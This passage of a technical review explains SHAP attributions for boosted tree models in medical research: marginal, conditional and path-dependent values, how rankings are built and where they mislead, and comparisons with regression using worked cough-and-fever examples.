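- Path-dependent, cough split first: [(74 − 37) + (90 − 45)] / 2 = 41
- Path-dependent, fever split first: [(50 − 37) + (90 − 72)] / 2 = 15.5

Fever gets the rest of the 53 points in each case. Cough gets 5 more points than fever under the marginal rule and 2 more under the conditional rule. Under the path-dependent rule, cough gets 29 more points than fever with one tree and 22 fewer with the other, although both trees give every patient the same score.

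### Dependence on the layout of the tree

In a two-level tree, the predictor at the top gets its conditional expectation and the one below gets its marginal expectation. The last two columns of the table therefore mix the first two in opposite ways. Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022), in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*, call this the path dependency issue. At a split on an absent predictor, TreeSHAP divides the weight between the branches in proportion to their row counts, even if a known predictor makes one branch far more likely. In the example, 80% of people with a fever have a cough, but the cough-first tree sends only half the weight down the cough branch.

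The training algorithm chooses between the two layouts by a small margin. Scores average 74 with a cough and 0 without it, compared with 72 with a fever and 2 without it, so the first split is on cough. A slightly different sample of patients could put fever first.

Filom and colleagues prove in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* that path-dependent rankings can depend on how a tree stores a function. Their example uses two trees that compute the same function of two predictors but split on them in a different order. For 27% of the data, both trees predict 1, while the average prediction is 1.74. The first tree's path-dependent values for these rows are about −0.49 and −0.25, and the second tree's are about −0.29 and −0.45, so the order of the two predictors reverses. The marginal values are about −0.395 and −0.345 for both trees. Filom and colleagues chose the numbers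 to make the two possible first splits reduce the variance almost equally, so training could easily produce either tree.

The effect also appears in fitted models. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) trained a random forest to predict whether people had used LSD from whether they had used ten other drugs. TreeSHAP's values roughly followed the marginal Shapley values, but were larger for the most predictive drug and somewhat smaller for the others. Frye and colleagues' explanation is that trees tend to split on strong predictors first, and TreeSHAP gives larger values to predictors used in early splits.

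The difference between path-dependent and marginal values was small in other data. Campbell, Roder and colleagues (2021), in *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles*, compared both TreeSHAP algorithms with their own method, which stops at the first split on an absent predictor. In their synthetic and clinical data, path-dependent and marginal values were much closer to each other than to the new method's values. Large ensembles may cancel part of the effect of tree layout. If half the trees in a model split on cough first and half on fever first, the values for the patient above average 28.25 and 24.75, midway between the marginal and the conditional ones. The cancellation is incomplete when one predictor usually comes first.

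Marginal values, which shap computes when given background data, avoid the problem. The remaining dispute is whether to use marginal or conditional values, and there is one main objection to each.

### Credit for predictors the model does not use

Conditional values can credit a predictor that has no effect on the model's output. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a minimal example. Two yes-or-no predictors always agree, each value is equally common, and the model returns the first predictor. For a row where both are 1, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is ½. The marginal values are ½ for the first predictor and 0 for the second. The conditional values are ¼ for each, because knowing either predictor is enough to know the prediction.

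Chen and colleagues show the same thing in health data. They fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to 25,535 participants in the United States survey NHANES, using age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index (BMI). The marginal SHAP value of BMI was zero for everyone. When they included BMI among the predictors to be explained, its conditional SHAP values were not zero, and the other four predictors received less credit than before.

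Sundararajan and Najmi examined a lasso regression on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten predictors, but the conditional rule also gave credit to the other seven. They propose an axiom called Dummy, which requires that a predictor the model ignores get zero credit. They warn that an auditor who has confirmed that a model ignores a characteristic could still see credit for it and wrongly conclude that the model is sensitive to it.

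The reply is that such credit reflects information. BMI is correlated with waist circumference, so a person's BMI helps to predict what the model will output. Frye and colleagues show when this describes the data as well as the model. If the model's output equals the true probability of the outcome, then

$$v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=P(\text{outcome}\mid X_S=x_S),$$

which is the best possible prediction from the known predictors alone. They tested this on the drug data by training a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten predictors. They then divided the accuracy among the predictors according to how much each one added to the subsets. The result agreed with the conditional values of the single original forest.

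This is a good argument for conditional values when the question is which measurements are informative, but it doesn't mean that adding BMI would improve the mortality model. In Janzing and colleagues' example, the second predictor gets half the credit even though it adds nothing once the first is known.

A further difficulty is that the credit depends on which columns the researcher includes. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, derive what happens when a dataset contains an exact copy of a predictor. Suppose the data on cough and fever also contain the patient's own report of fever, which always agrees with the thermometer, and the model ignores it. Their formulas give these conditional values for the patient with both symptoms:

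| | Cough | Fever by thermometer | Fever by report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional, without the report | 27.5 | 25.5 | – |
| Conditional, with the report | 24.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Marginal, with the report | 29 | 24 | 0 |

Cough's lead over the thermometer reading grows from 2 points to 10, while the two fever measurements together now have more credit than cough. The patient, the model and the illness are the same as before. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, suggest grouping dependent predictors and reporting the sum of their values. For fever, that sum would be 28.7, not the original 25.5. To get 25.5, the researcher would have to treat both measurements as a single player from the start.

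### Predictions for impossible patients

The main objection to marginal values is that they rely on the model's predictions for people who could not exist. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where the marginal rule can combine "never married" with "husband". Kumar and colleagues point to predictors calculated from other columns. If the third predictor is defined as the product of the first two, almost every row that mixes values from different people will break that rule. The training data contain no such rows, so the model's predictions for them may have little to do with what it learned.

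Every combination occurs in the cough-and-fever data, so the marginal rule only gets the weights wrong. It gives cough without fever a weight of 50%, when only 20% of people with a cough have no fever. With dozens of correlated laboratory values, many hybrid rows will not resemble any real patient. A boosted model still returns a number for them, because every tree assigns any row to one of its leaves. But different trees may group the row with different patients, and the sum of their outputs can be a prediction that no real patient would get.

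Frye and colleagues compared marginal and conditional values on a task with a known answer. They simulated 10,000 rows with 20 predictors that normally agreed with one another, apart from noise. In 1% of the rows, the first five predictors disagreed with the rest. An isolation forest, a tree-based model for finding outliers, identified these rows perfectly. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong unless those five predictors received the five largest values. Marginal values were wrong for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while conditional values were wrong far less often.

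The test is hard for marginal values because mixing values from different rows creates the disagreement that the forest is meant to detect. A model of disease risk may be less sensitive to unusual combinations. The experiment still shows that tree models can have this problem and that the errors can change which predictors rank highest.

Evaluating a model on unrealistic rows can also hide its effect on real people. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty on its direct use of sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The marginal value of sex fell to zero in the second network, but the conditional values were similar for both. The second network could reproduce the first one's predictions because other columns carried much of the same information as sex.

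Janzing and colleagues answer the objection about impossible patients by separating a person's actual characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. Those numbers cause the output, whatever the causal relations between the characteristics. Anyone can enter "never married" and "husband" into a program, and the program's response is a fact about the program. On this view, the marginal rule gives the expected output after setting the known inputs by hand and leaving the distribution of the others unchanged. A marginal value of zero for sex therefore correctly describes how the second network responds to that column.

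The reply works if the question is how the function responds to its inputs, but it doesn't help an auditor who wants to know whether men and women receive different predictions. Conditional values can also mislead an auditor. Ter-Minassian and colleagues describe a model that recommends surgery based only on sex, in a population where men are more often eligible for it. Eligibility gets a positive conditional value although the model ignores it, so the model looks fairer than it is. For either audit, it would be more direct to compare predictions by sex and then change the recorded sex while holding the other inputs fixed.

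### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues argue that which of the two rules is right depends on the purpose. Their loan and gene experiments support this to different degrees.

The loan experiment, in which they set each applicant's predictors to their averages one by one, could hardly have turned out differently. The model was a logistic regression, which is linear on the log-odds scale. For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$ and predictor means $\mu_i$, the marginal SHAP value is

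$$\phi_i=\beta_i\,(x_i-\mu_i).$$

This is exactly how much the log-odds fall when predictor $i$ moves to its mean, so ranking by marginal values gives the fastest possible decrease by definition. The experiment illustrates what marginal values measure, but a real applicant who raises their income may change other inputs at the same time.

The gene experiment has an independent standard of success, because Chen and colleagues knew which genes produced the simulated drug response. The reason conditional values did better with the lasso is visible in a smaller simulation of theirs, with the model $x_1+2x_2+3x_3$, normally distributed predictors with mean 0 and variance 1, and a row where all three equal 1. The marginal values are 1, 2 and 3. If the second and third predictors have correlation $\rho$ and the first is independent of both, the conditional values are

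$$\phi_1=1,\qquad \phi_2=2+\frac{\rho}{2},\qquad \phi_3=3-\frac{\rho}{2}.$$

At a correlation of 0.9, the last two are 2.45 and 2.55. This sharing helps when a lasso has kept one gene and dropped an equally informative neighbour. It also leaves strongly correlated predictors almost tied, so their order in a ranking means little.

Marginal values from the elastic net did about as well as the conditional values. Preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds.

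Other comparisons in this dispute show only that the two rules differ, which nobody disputes, because each comparison takes one rule's values as the truth. Janzing and colleagues measured the errors of both rules on linear models and found marginal values more accurate, but they took $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ as the truth, which is the marginal value itself. Aas and colleagues describe TreeSHAP as potentially highly inaccurate when predictors are dependent, but they take the conditional values as the truth.

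Chen and colleagues' labels for the two rules, "true to the model" and "true to the data", are useful but imprecise. Ter-Minassian and colleagues give an example in which marginal values also depend on the data. A model adds a cholesterol measure, spread evenly between −1 and 2, to a blood sugar measure, spread evenly between 0 and 3. For a patient with 0 on both, the marginal values are −0.5 and −1.5. They differ because the patient's blood sugar is further from the cohort's average, even though the model treats the two inputs identically. The same patient would get different values in another hospital's cohort if its averages were different. Conditional values describe the data only as well as the model does, so they omit any relationship the model has missed.

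Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to replace the cohort with a single comparison row. For a loan applicant, the researcher could choose a row with the same age, so that age gets no credit and the explanation covers only what the applicant can change. When no single row is a convincing choice, they suggest averaging over random rows instead, which is the marginal rule.

Kumar and colleagues reject both rules as general measures of importance. They object that conditional values require a model of how all the predictors are related, while marginal values require predictions for unrealistic rows. They also describe a problem that remains when the predictors are independent. If a model multiplies independent predictors that each average zero, every predictor gets an equal share of the prediction, whatever its value. For values of 1, 2 and 10, the prediction is 20 and each predictor gets about 6.7.

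These criticisms apply most strongly to a bar chart of importance that isn't tied to a stated question. Marginal values are reasonable for asking how the fitted model responds to its inputs, while conditional values are better suited to asking which measurements are informative. Neither identifies the causes of the outcome. Causal Shapley values are meant to, but they require assumptions about which predictors affect which.

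### Estimating conditional values

Many medical researchers want to know which measurements are informative, but neither TreeSHAP algorithm computes conditional values. To get them, a researcher has to estimate how the absent predictors are distributed given the known ones, for every coalition the calculation uses. With ten predictors, there are 1,022 coalitions that are neither empty nor complete.

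Averaging over matching patients works only with a few coarse predictors. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a patient whose every value is unique in the data, as is common with precise laboratory measurements. Knowing any single value then identifies the patient, so whichever predictor comes first in the order gets all the credit. Averaging over the orders then gives all predictors the same SHAP value, even those the model ignores. In the diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of noise would make BMI and sex equally important. Averaging over similar patients instead of identical ones avoids this, but the values then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

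Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, compared the main alternatives in simulations and on real datasets. They fall into two groups:

- Monte Carlo methods generate plausible values for the absent predictors and average the model's predictions. Some assume a known type of distribution, such as the multivariate normal, and others learn the distribution with a generative model.
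- Regression methods skip this step and predict the model's output directly from the known predictors. They can do so because the conditional expectation is the prediction with the smallest mean squared error. A researcher can fit one regression per coalition or a single regression that handles all of them.

Methods that assumed the right type of distribution, or nearly so, were generally the most accurate. When the distribution is unknown, Olsen and colleagues recommend a generative model or a regression similar in form to the model under study. For boosted trees, that suggests fitting further boosted trees to the original model's predictions.

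The regression methods are often slow to train but quick to produce explanations, while the Monte Carlo methods are often quick to train but slow to produce explanations. A ranking needs explanations for hundreds or thousands of patients, so the longer training may be worthwhile. The estimates still contain error from the additional model. Strongly correlated predictors often have similar conditional values, so a small error can reverse their order.

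## From individual attributions to a ranking

Whichever rule a researcher chooses for absent predictors, the result is a table with one SHAP value for every predictor in every row. A ranking needs a single number per predictor. The usual one is the mean absolute SHAP value,

$$I_i=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_i^{(k)}\bigr|,$$

where $\phi_i^{(k)}$ is the SHAP value of predictor $i$ in row $k$ and $n$ is the number of rows. It has the same unit as the model's output, such as points or log-odds.

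In the original cough-and-fever tree, where the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the SHAP values for cough are 35, 15, −35 and −15, so their mean absolute value is 25. The values for fever are 30, −30, 10 and −10, so their mean absolute value is 20 and cough ranks first. The signed values average zero for both symptoms, so a plain average couldn't rank them.

### What the average hides

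The bars have no signs, so they do not show whether a predictor raises or lowers the prediction. A harmful exposure and a protective treatment can have bars of the same length.

Averaging also shrinks large effects that few patients have. Suppose a yes-or-no predictor adds $b$ points to the scores of the share $p$ of patients who have it. Its marginal SHAP value is $b(1-p)$ for those patients and $-bp$ for the rest, so its mean absolute value is $2bp(1-p)$. A mutation that adds 50 points for 1% of patients therefore has a mean absolute value of 0.99 and ranks below a habit that adds 2 points for half of all patients, which has a value of 1.

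Predictor rankings can differ between subgroups under the same model. Among patients with a cough, the mean absolute SHAP value is 30 for fever and 25 for cough, so fever ranks first. Among patients without a cough, the values are 10 for fever and 25 for cough, so cough ranks first, as it does in the overall ranking.

The bar chart can hide an interaction completely. The additive model built from one-split trees misses the interaction and gives scores of 70, 30, 20 and −20 instead of 90, 10, 0 and 0. Its mean absolute SHAP values are also 25 and 20, so its bar chart is the same as that of a model that captures the interaction.

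### Beeswarm and dependence plots

A beeswarm plot shows the individual SHAP values behind each bar. Each predictor has a row with one dot per patient. The dot's horizontal position gives the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the patient's value of the predictor is low (blue) or high (red). Dots pile up where many patients have similar SHAP values.

Lundberg and colleagues drew such a plot for an earlier mortality model with 14 predictors and 9,932 people. For age, the colour changed smoothly along the line as the predicted risk rose. Systolic blood pressure had a large effect only for a minority of people with high readings. Many measurements had long tails to the right but not to the left, so extreme values could raise the predicted risk a lot, but no value could lower it much.

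A dependence plot shows one predictor, with its value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. If patients with the same blood pressure have different SHAP values for it, the dots spread out vertically. In the mortality model, colouring the dots by age showed that age explained most of the spread. High blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that high pressure is less surprising in older people, and that it may take years to cause fatal complications.

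In a dependence plot of marginal SHAP values, vertical spread is a sign of interaction, because a model that only adds up separate effects gives the same SHAP value to everyone with the same value of the predictor. Conditional SHAP values can also spread because the predictors are correlated, and so can path-dependent values when the trees have more than one level.

### Effect on predictions or loss of accuracy

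Mean absolute SHAP values measure how far a predictor moves the predictions. Most other importance measures concern the model's error:

- Gain adds up the reduction in training error from every split on the predictor.
- Permutation importance is the rise in error after the researcher shuffles the predictor's column.
- SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) applies the Shapley formula to the error instead of to a single prediction. It divides the total reduction in error among the predictors.
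- Leave-one-covariate-out is the rise in error after the researcher refits the model without the predictor.

Split count, which is simply the number of splits on a predictor, measures neither.

In the cough-and-fever tree, the squared error around the mean score is 5,700 over the four cases. The split on cough removes 2,500 of it and the splits on fever remove the other 3,200, so fever ranks first by gain. A tree that splits on fever first makes the same predictions but gives 1,600 to fever and 4,100 to cough. The SAGE values are the averages over these two orders. The other measures follow from the same four scores:

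| Measure | Cough | Fever |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value (points) | 25 | 20 |
| Gain, cough split first | 2,500 | 3,200 |
| Gain, fever split first | 4,100 | 1,600 |
| Split count, cough split first | 1 | 2 |
| Permutation importance | 8,200 | 6,400 |
| SAGE | 3,300 | 2,400 |
| Leave-one-covariate-out | 4,100 | 3,200 |

All the error measures are squared errors summed over the four cases. Permutation importance is twice as large as leave-one-covariate-out here because the original model still relies on the shuffled values, while a refitted model can predict from averages instead. The second split on fever separates patients whose scores are almost the same, so it adds to the split count but adds very little to the gain.

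Lundberg and colleagues used this tree to show that gain, like the Saabas method, is inconsistent. The simpler tree outputs 80 when both symptoms are present and 0 otherwise. Cough has a gain of 3,200 in that tree but only 2,500 in the original tree, where it matters more.

Gain does have one property that mean absolute SHAP values lack. Sun (2022), in *Individualized and Global Feature Attributions for Gradient Boosted Trees*, shows that a predictor's gain in one tree equals

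$$\frac1\nu\sum_{\text{rows}}(\text{attribution})\times(\text{residual before the tree}),$$

where $\nu$ is the learning rate and the attribution is a variant of the Saabas method. For cough, the attributions are 25, 25, −25 and −25, and the residuals are 65, −15, −25 and −25. The products add up to 2,500. An attribution therefore adds to the gain only if it moves the prediction towards the outcome.

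The formula for the mean absolute SHAP value does not contain the outcome, so replacing every outcome in the test data with a random number would not change the ranking. Sun calls this way of ranking predictors "merely heuristic" and proposes multiplying attributions by residuals on held-out rows instead. Held-out rows matter because gain on the training rows also increases with overfitting.

The two kinds of measure can disagree strongly even when the model is correct. The mutation and the habit had almost equal mean absolute SHAP values. But if they are independent of the other predictors, leaving out the mutation raises the mean squared error by $b^2p(1-p)=24.75$, while leaving out the habit raises it by 1, because squared error gives much more weight to a few large mistakes than to many small ones. A paper that claims a predictor improves prediction should therefore report an error measure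 on held-out data as well as the SHAP ranking.

### Choices that change the order

Predictors in a risk model can rank differently on the log-odds scale than on the probability scale. Suppose smoking matters only for people under 60, where it raises the risk from 1% to 4%, and diabetes matters only for people 60 and over, where it raises the risk from 40% to 50%. Half the people are under 60, half smoke and half have diabetes, and the three traits are independent. By mean absolute SHAP value, smoking ranks above diabetes on the log-odds scale and below it on the probability scale.

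| | Change in log-odds | Change in risk | Mean absolute SHAP, log-odds | Mean absolute SHAP, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 1.42 | 3 points | 0.35 | 0.75 points |
| Diabetes | 0.41 | 10 points | 0.10 | 2.5 points |

Smoking ranks above diabetes on the log-odds scale but below it on the probability scale. The log-odds scale suits questions about relative changes in the odds, and the probability scale suits questions about how many patients are affected.

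The order also depends on which patients are averaged and on the background data. Suppose the cough-and-fever tree is used at a respiratory clinic where 70% of patients have a cough, and half have a fever whether or not they cough. With the original background data, the mean absolute values for the clinic's patients are 25 for cough and 24 for fever. With the clinic's own patients as background data, they are 21 for cough and 28 for fever, which puts fever first. The value for cough falls because most of the patients in the comparison also have a cough.

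Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that attributions are meaningful only relative to such choices and that studies should report them. For a ranking, the methods section should at least state the output scale, which rows were averaged and the background data.

### Groups of predictors

Many predictors enter a model as several columns. One-hot coding, for example, turns a category such as region into one yes-or-no column per region. Suppose two of four equally common regions add 6 points to the score, the other two subtract 6, and the model gives each column its own effect. Each column then has a mean absolute SHAP value of 2.25. Income, with a mean absolute SHAP value of 4, ranks above all four columns, even though region moves every prediction by 6 points.

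To rank the region as a whole, the researcher should add the SHAP values of its columns within each row first, and only then take absolute values and average. For a group of predictors $G$,

$$I_G=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Bigl|\sum_{i\in G}\phi_i^{(k)}\Bigr|\;\le\;\sum_{i\in G}I_i .$$

For someone in the first region, the four values are 4.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 1.5, which sum to 6. The group's mean absolute value is also 6, so region ranks above income. Adding the four bars instead would give 9, because the bars use absolute values, which prevents positive and negative values within a row from partly cancelling.

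The same applies to a psychological construct that a questionnaire measures with several items. If each of nine independent items adds or subtracts one point from the prediction, each item has a mean absolute SHAP value of 1, while their sum has a mean absolute value of about 2.5. If the items always push the prediction in the same direction, that value is 9. Entering depression as nine items and income as one column therefore makes depression look less important in the ranking.

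Splitting a construct into several predictors can change its total SHAP value, even when the values are added within each row. In the simpler tree, compare a patient who has cough and fever with a patient who has neither. Each symptom gets 40 of the 80 points. Suppose the data instead record fever as two items and the model requires both. The three predictors then share the 80 points equally, so cough falls to 26.7 and fever rises to 53.3 in total. Kumar and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious whether related variables should count as separate players. The researcher has to decide this on substantive grounds, preferably before seeing the ranking.

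### Why a short bar does not prove a predictor unused

Researchers also use SHAP rankings to drop low-ranked predictors. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) consider a predictor safe to discard if the model gives the same prediction for any two rows that differ only in that predictor. They found that a predictor can fail this test even when its marginal SHAP value is exactly zero in every real row.

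A small example shows how. Adults take drug A or drug B, and children take only drug C. Half the patients are children, a quarter are adults on drug A and a quarter are adults on drug B. The model gives these scores, with combinations that never occur in brackets:

| | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 40 | 60 | (50) |
| Child | (80) | (20) | 50 |

For an adult on drug A, the average score is 50 when neither feature is known, 50 when only the age group is known, 60 when only the drug is known, and 40 when both are known. The average is 60 for the drug alone because the marginal rule also counts children on drug A. The SHAP value of the drug is therefore [(60 − 50) + (40 − 50)] / 2 = 0. It is also zero for adults on drug B and for children. The SHAP value of age group is −10 for adults on drug A and +10 for adults on drug B, although these patients differ only in the drug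 they take.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an example with two numerical predictors whose values lie on a ring. They used a linear program to choose the model's values away from the ring so that one predictor's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring. Such examples prove that a SHAP value of zero does not guarantee that a predictor is unimportant. However, they require carefully chosen predictions for rows outside the data, and they do not show how often a trained model behaves this way.

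The remedy is to shuffle each column of the data independently, then use the shuffled rows both as background data and as the rows to explain. In the drug example, the shuffled data include children on drugs A and B, for whom the drug's SHAP value is 20 or −20. The drug's mean absolute SHAP value rises from 0 to 5, the same as age group's.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a predictor's SHAP value is zero for every combination of values that shuffling can produce, the model does not depend on it. They also give a bound for small values. For a model with $d$ predictors and outputs between 0 and 1, suppose a predictor's mean absolute SHAP value on the shuffled distribution is at most $\varepsilon$. Then there is a function $g$ that does not use the predictor and satisfies

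$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\bigl[(f(X)-g(X))^2\bigr]<d^2\varepsilon .$$

The bound is loose in practice. A constant prediction already has a mean squared difference of at most 0.25 from such a model, so with 79 predictors the theorem is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.00004. The average is also over shuffled rows, and real patients may be only a small part of them.

The theorem covers marginal SHAP values, so it applies to the marginal version of TreeSHAP but not to path-dependent values. A similar result holds for KernelSHAP, a regression-based approximation that works with any model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not recommend SHAP as a first choice for removing predictors. Boosted trees allow more direct checks. If no tree splits on a predictor, the model does not use it. To test whether the model needs a predictor, the researcher can refit without it and compare the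 errors on held-out data.

### Credit for predictors that cannot change the prediction

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) raise a different objection, about single predictions, in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call a set of predictors sufficient if fixing its members at the patient's values guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the other predictors take. A predictor is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any member were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

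One of their examples is a Boolean function, whose inputs and output are all yes or no. The model returns the result of test A for adults and test B for children. Take an adult with a negative test A and a positive test B. Age group and test A determine the negative prediction, so test B is irrelevant. If all eight input combinations are equally common, the SHAP values are −0.25 for age group, −0.375 for test A and +0.125 for test B. Test B gets a nonzero value because the Shapley formula includes coalitions in which the age group is unknown, and a positive test B then makes a positive prediction more likely.

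A relevant predictor can also have a SHAP value of 0. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives the example of a regression tree that predicts 1 whenever the first predictor is 1. When the first predictor is 0, the tree predicts 1.5 if the second is 1 and −0.5 if the second is 0. For a row where both are 1, the first predictor alone guarantees the prediction, but its SHAP value is 0 and the second predictor's is 0.25.

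Over all four equally weighted rows, the mean absolute SHAP values are 0.25 for the first predictor and 0.5 for the second. This ranking is reasonable, because leaving out the second predictor raises the total squared error by 2, while leaving out the first raises it by 1.25. The counterexample shows that one row's SHAP values can mislead someone who wants to know what guarantees that row's prediction, not that the average ranks the predictors wrongly.

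*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that these are not isolated cases. For every number of predictors from three up, there are Boolean functions in which an irrelevant predictor gets credit. With four or more, there are also functions in which an irrelevant predictor gets credit while a relevant one gets none.

The follow-up *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) looked for such cases in published models, including a decision tree for diagnosing meningitis. In 151 of the tree's 768 possible inputs, or 19.7%, an irrelevant predictor had a larger absolute SHAP value than a relevant one. That is a share of possible inputs, and patients may rarely have those combinations of values. The study also built five models from public datasets and tested up to 200 rows from each. The share of tested rows with this problem ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%, with the highest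 figure coming from 66 records of patients recovering from surgery.

One of the meningitis cases suggests how to interpret the irrelevant predictor's credit. The patient has no petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin). Their absence is irrelevant to the prediction but gets a SHAP value of −0.143, while vomiting and place of residence, which are both relevant, get 0.045 each. In this tree, petechiae alone guarantee the prediction that the patient received, so learning that a patient has none makes that prediction less likely as long as the other symptoms are unknown. The negative value describes this effect correctly, even though this patient's other characteristics are enough to determine the prediction.

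*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* also answers objections to the earlier papers, the most important being that relevance and SHAP values may simply measure different things. The paper replies that no reasonable meaning of importance could give zero to the predictor that decides the outcome and a large value to one that plays no part, and that earlier work guaranteed zero credit for predictors without influence. For marginal SHAP values, that guarantee covers only predictors that never change the model's output for any row, so it doesn't apply to test B or petechiae, which both change the output for other patients. The objection is therefore largely right about the mathematics, though the paper is right that many readers would take a zero to mean that a predictor played no part.

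Other critics noted that the examples are small and other definitions of SHAP values exist. The paper cites the published trees in response, and reports that first experiments with fixed comparison rows produced even more such cases. Létoffé and colleagues add an example with a continuous function, so the problem does not depend on yes-or-no outputs.

Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but replace the expected prediction with a test of sufficiency. A coalition's value is 1 if knowing its features guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. For the adult with two test results, age group and test A get ½ each and test B gets 0. Létoffé and colleagues' program, nuSHAP, estimates these scores by sampling. On three datasets with XGBoost models, its rankings had little in common with SHAP's. The average rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for identical rankings, ranged from 0.05 to 0.43.

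For a predicted risk, the user of nuSHAP has to decide how large a change counts as a different prediction. If any change counts, almost every predictor in a boosted model will be relevant, because changing any one of them slightly shifts the sum of thousands of trees. If only large changes count, the ranking depends on the threshold.

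## What the combination does well, compared with regression and other models

Boosted trees can find patterns that a standard regression includes only if the researcher adds them by hand. A logistic or Cox regression usually gives each predictor one coefficient. If risk is high at both very low and very high BMI, or starts to rise only above a certain blood pressure, the researcher has to anticipate this and add a term for it. Interactions are harder to anticipate because there are so many possible ones. A study with 100 predictors has 4,950 pairs to consider (Yan, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026, *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*). Boosted trees try thresholds on every available predictor at each split, so curves and interactions enter the model if they reduce the loss enough.

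The trees also need little data preparation. Each split only compares a predictor with a threshold, so age in years and a hormone level in nanograms can enter the model without rescaling. Lundberg and colleagues gave their boosted models the original measurements, with missing values left in. For the linear models and neural networks they used as comparisons, they replaced each missing value with the predictor's mean and put all the predictors on a common scale.

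The viewpoint article *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* lists the handling of missing data and complex interactions among the strengths of XGBoost and LightGBM, and lower interpretability as their weakness. SHAP values reduce this weakness. A linear regression's coefficients allow each patient's prediction to be broken down exactly by predictor, and TreeSHAP does the same for tree models that include curved relationships and interactions.

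### The medical demonstrations

The founding evidence for the combination comes from Lundberg and colleagues, who compared boosted trees with linear models and neural networks on three medical datasets. They repeated each comparison on 100 random splits into training and test data. Boosted trees had the highest average accuracy on all three datasets, with these P-values:

| Dataset | Rows | Predictors | Outcome | Against linear model | Against neural network |
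|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 14,407 people | 79 | Death over twenty years | < 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Kidney disease | 10,745 visits by 3,939 patients | 333 | End-stage disease within four years | < 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Hospital procedures | 147,000 procedures | 2,185 | Duration | < 0.01 | < 0.01 |

This comparison tests the models, not the SHAP values. The lead over the neural network in the kidney data could be chance. The P-values probably also overstate the certainty of the other results, because random splits of one dataset share most of their rows. Lundberg and colleagues appear to have split the kidney data by visit, so one patient's visits could be in both the training and the test data, which may favour flexible models.

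People often prefer regression because its coefficients are easy to read. The same team addressed this reason with a simulation that kept the real predictor values from the mortality data but replaced the outcome with a simulated risk that depended only on age and BMI. In 11 steps, they changed the effect of BMI from a straight line to a U-shape. At each step they fitted boosted trees and a lasso logistic regression, then added up the SHAP values of all the predictors that did not affect the outcome.

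The lasso predicted better than the boosted trees as long as the effect of BMI was close to a straight line. As the effect became more curved, the lasso lost accuracy and gave increasing credit to irrelevant predictors. Some of these have curved relationships with age or BMI, so the lasso could use them to approximate the curve. The boosted trees credited only age and BMI throughout. Since the team used SHAP values for both models, the difference must come from the models. A simple model of the wrong shape can therefore be misleading about which predictors matter, even though every coefficient is visible.

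Two features of the design favoured the trees. The lasso had no squared term for BMI, which a careful analyst might have added, and the outcomes contained no noise, because both models learned from exact simulated probabilities instead of deaths and survivals. With noisy outcomes, boosted trees also assign importance to irrelevant predictors. Dunn, Mingardi and Zhuo (2021), in *Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection*, trained XGBoost on up to 5,000 simulated rows in which three of six predictors were irrelevant. With all 5,000 rows, each irrelevant predictor still received about 7% of the total SHAP importance, compared with 14% for each of the two weaker real ones. Dunn and colleagues work for the company behind a competing tree method, which did much better in their tests.

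Lundberg and colleagues scored eight explanation methods on 21 metrics of their own design, using three types of model on the kidney data and two synthetic datasets. TreeSHAP performed best overall. They also asked people to divide the credit in 12 simple scenarios, and Shapley-based methods matched the consensus in all of them. These results concern how well TreeSHAP describes a fitted model, not how accurate the model is.

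The risk patterns that Lundberg and colleagues found are harder to classify. In the mortality model, the difference in risk between men and women was largest at age 60, which they suggest was due to cardiovascular deaths among men. In the kidney model, risk began to rise at a systolic blood pressure of about 125. A high white blood cell count also increased the risk associated with high blood urea nitrogen, a marker of poor kidney function, and they suggest inflammation as the reason. Agreement with medical knowledge is reassuring, but nobody knew the correct answers in advance, and people can often find a plausible explanation for a pattern after seeing it.

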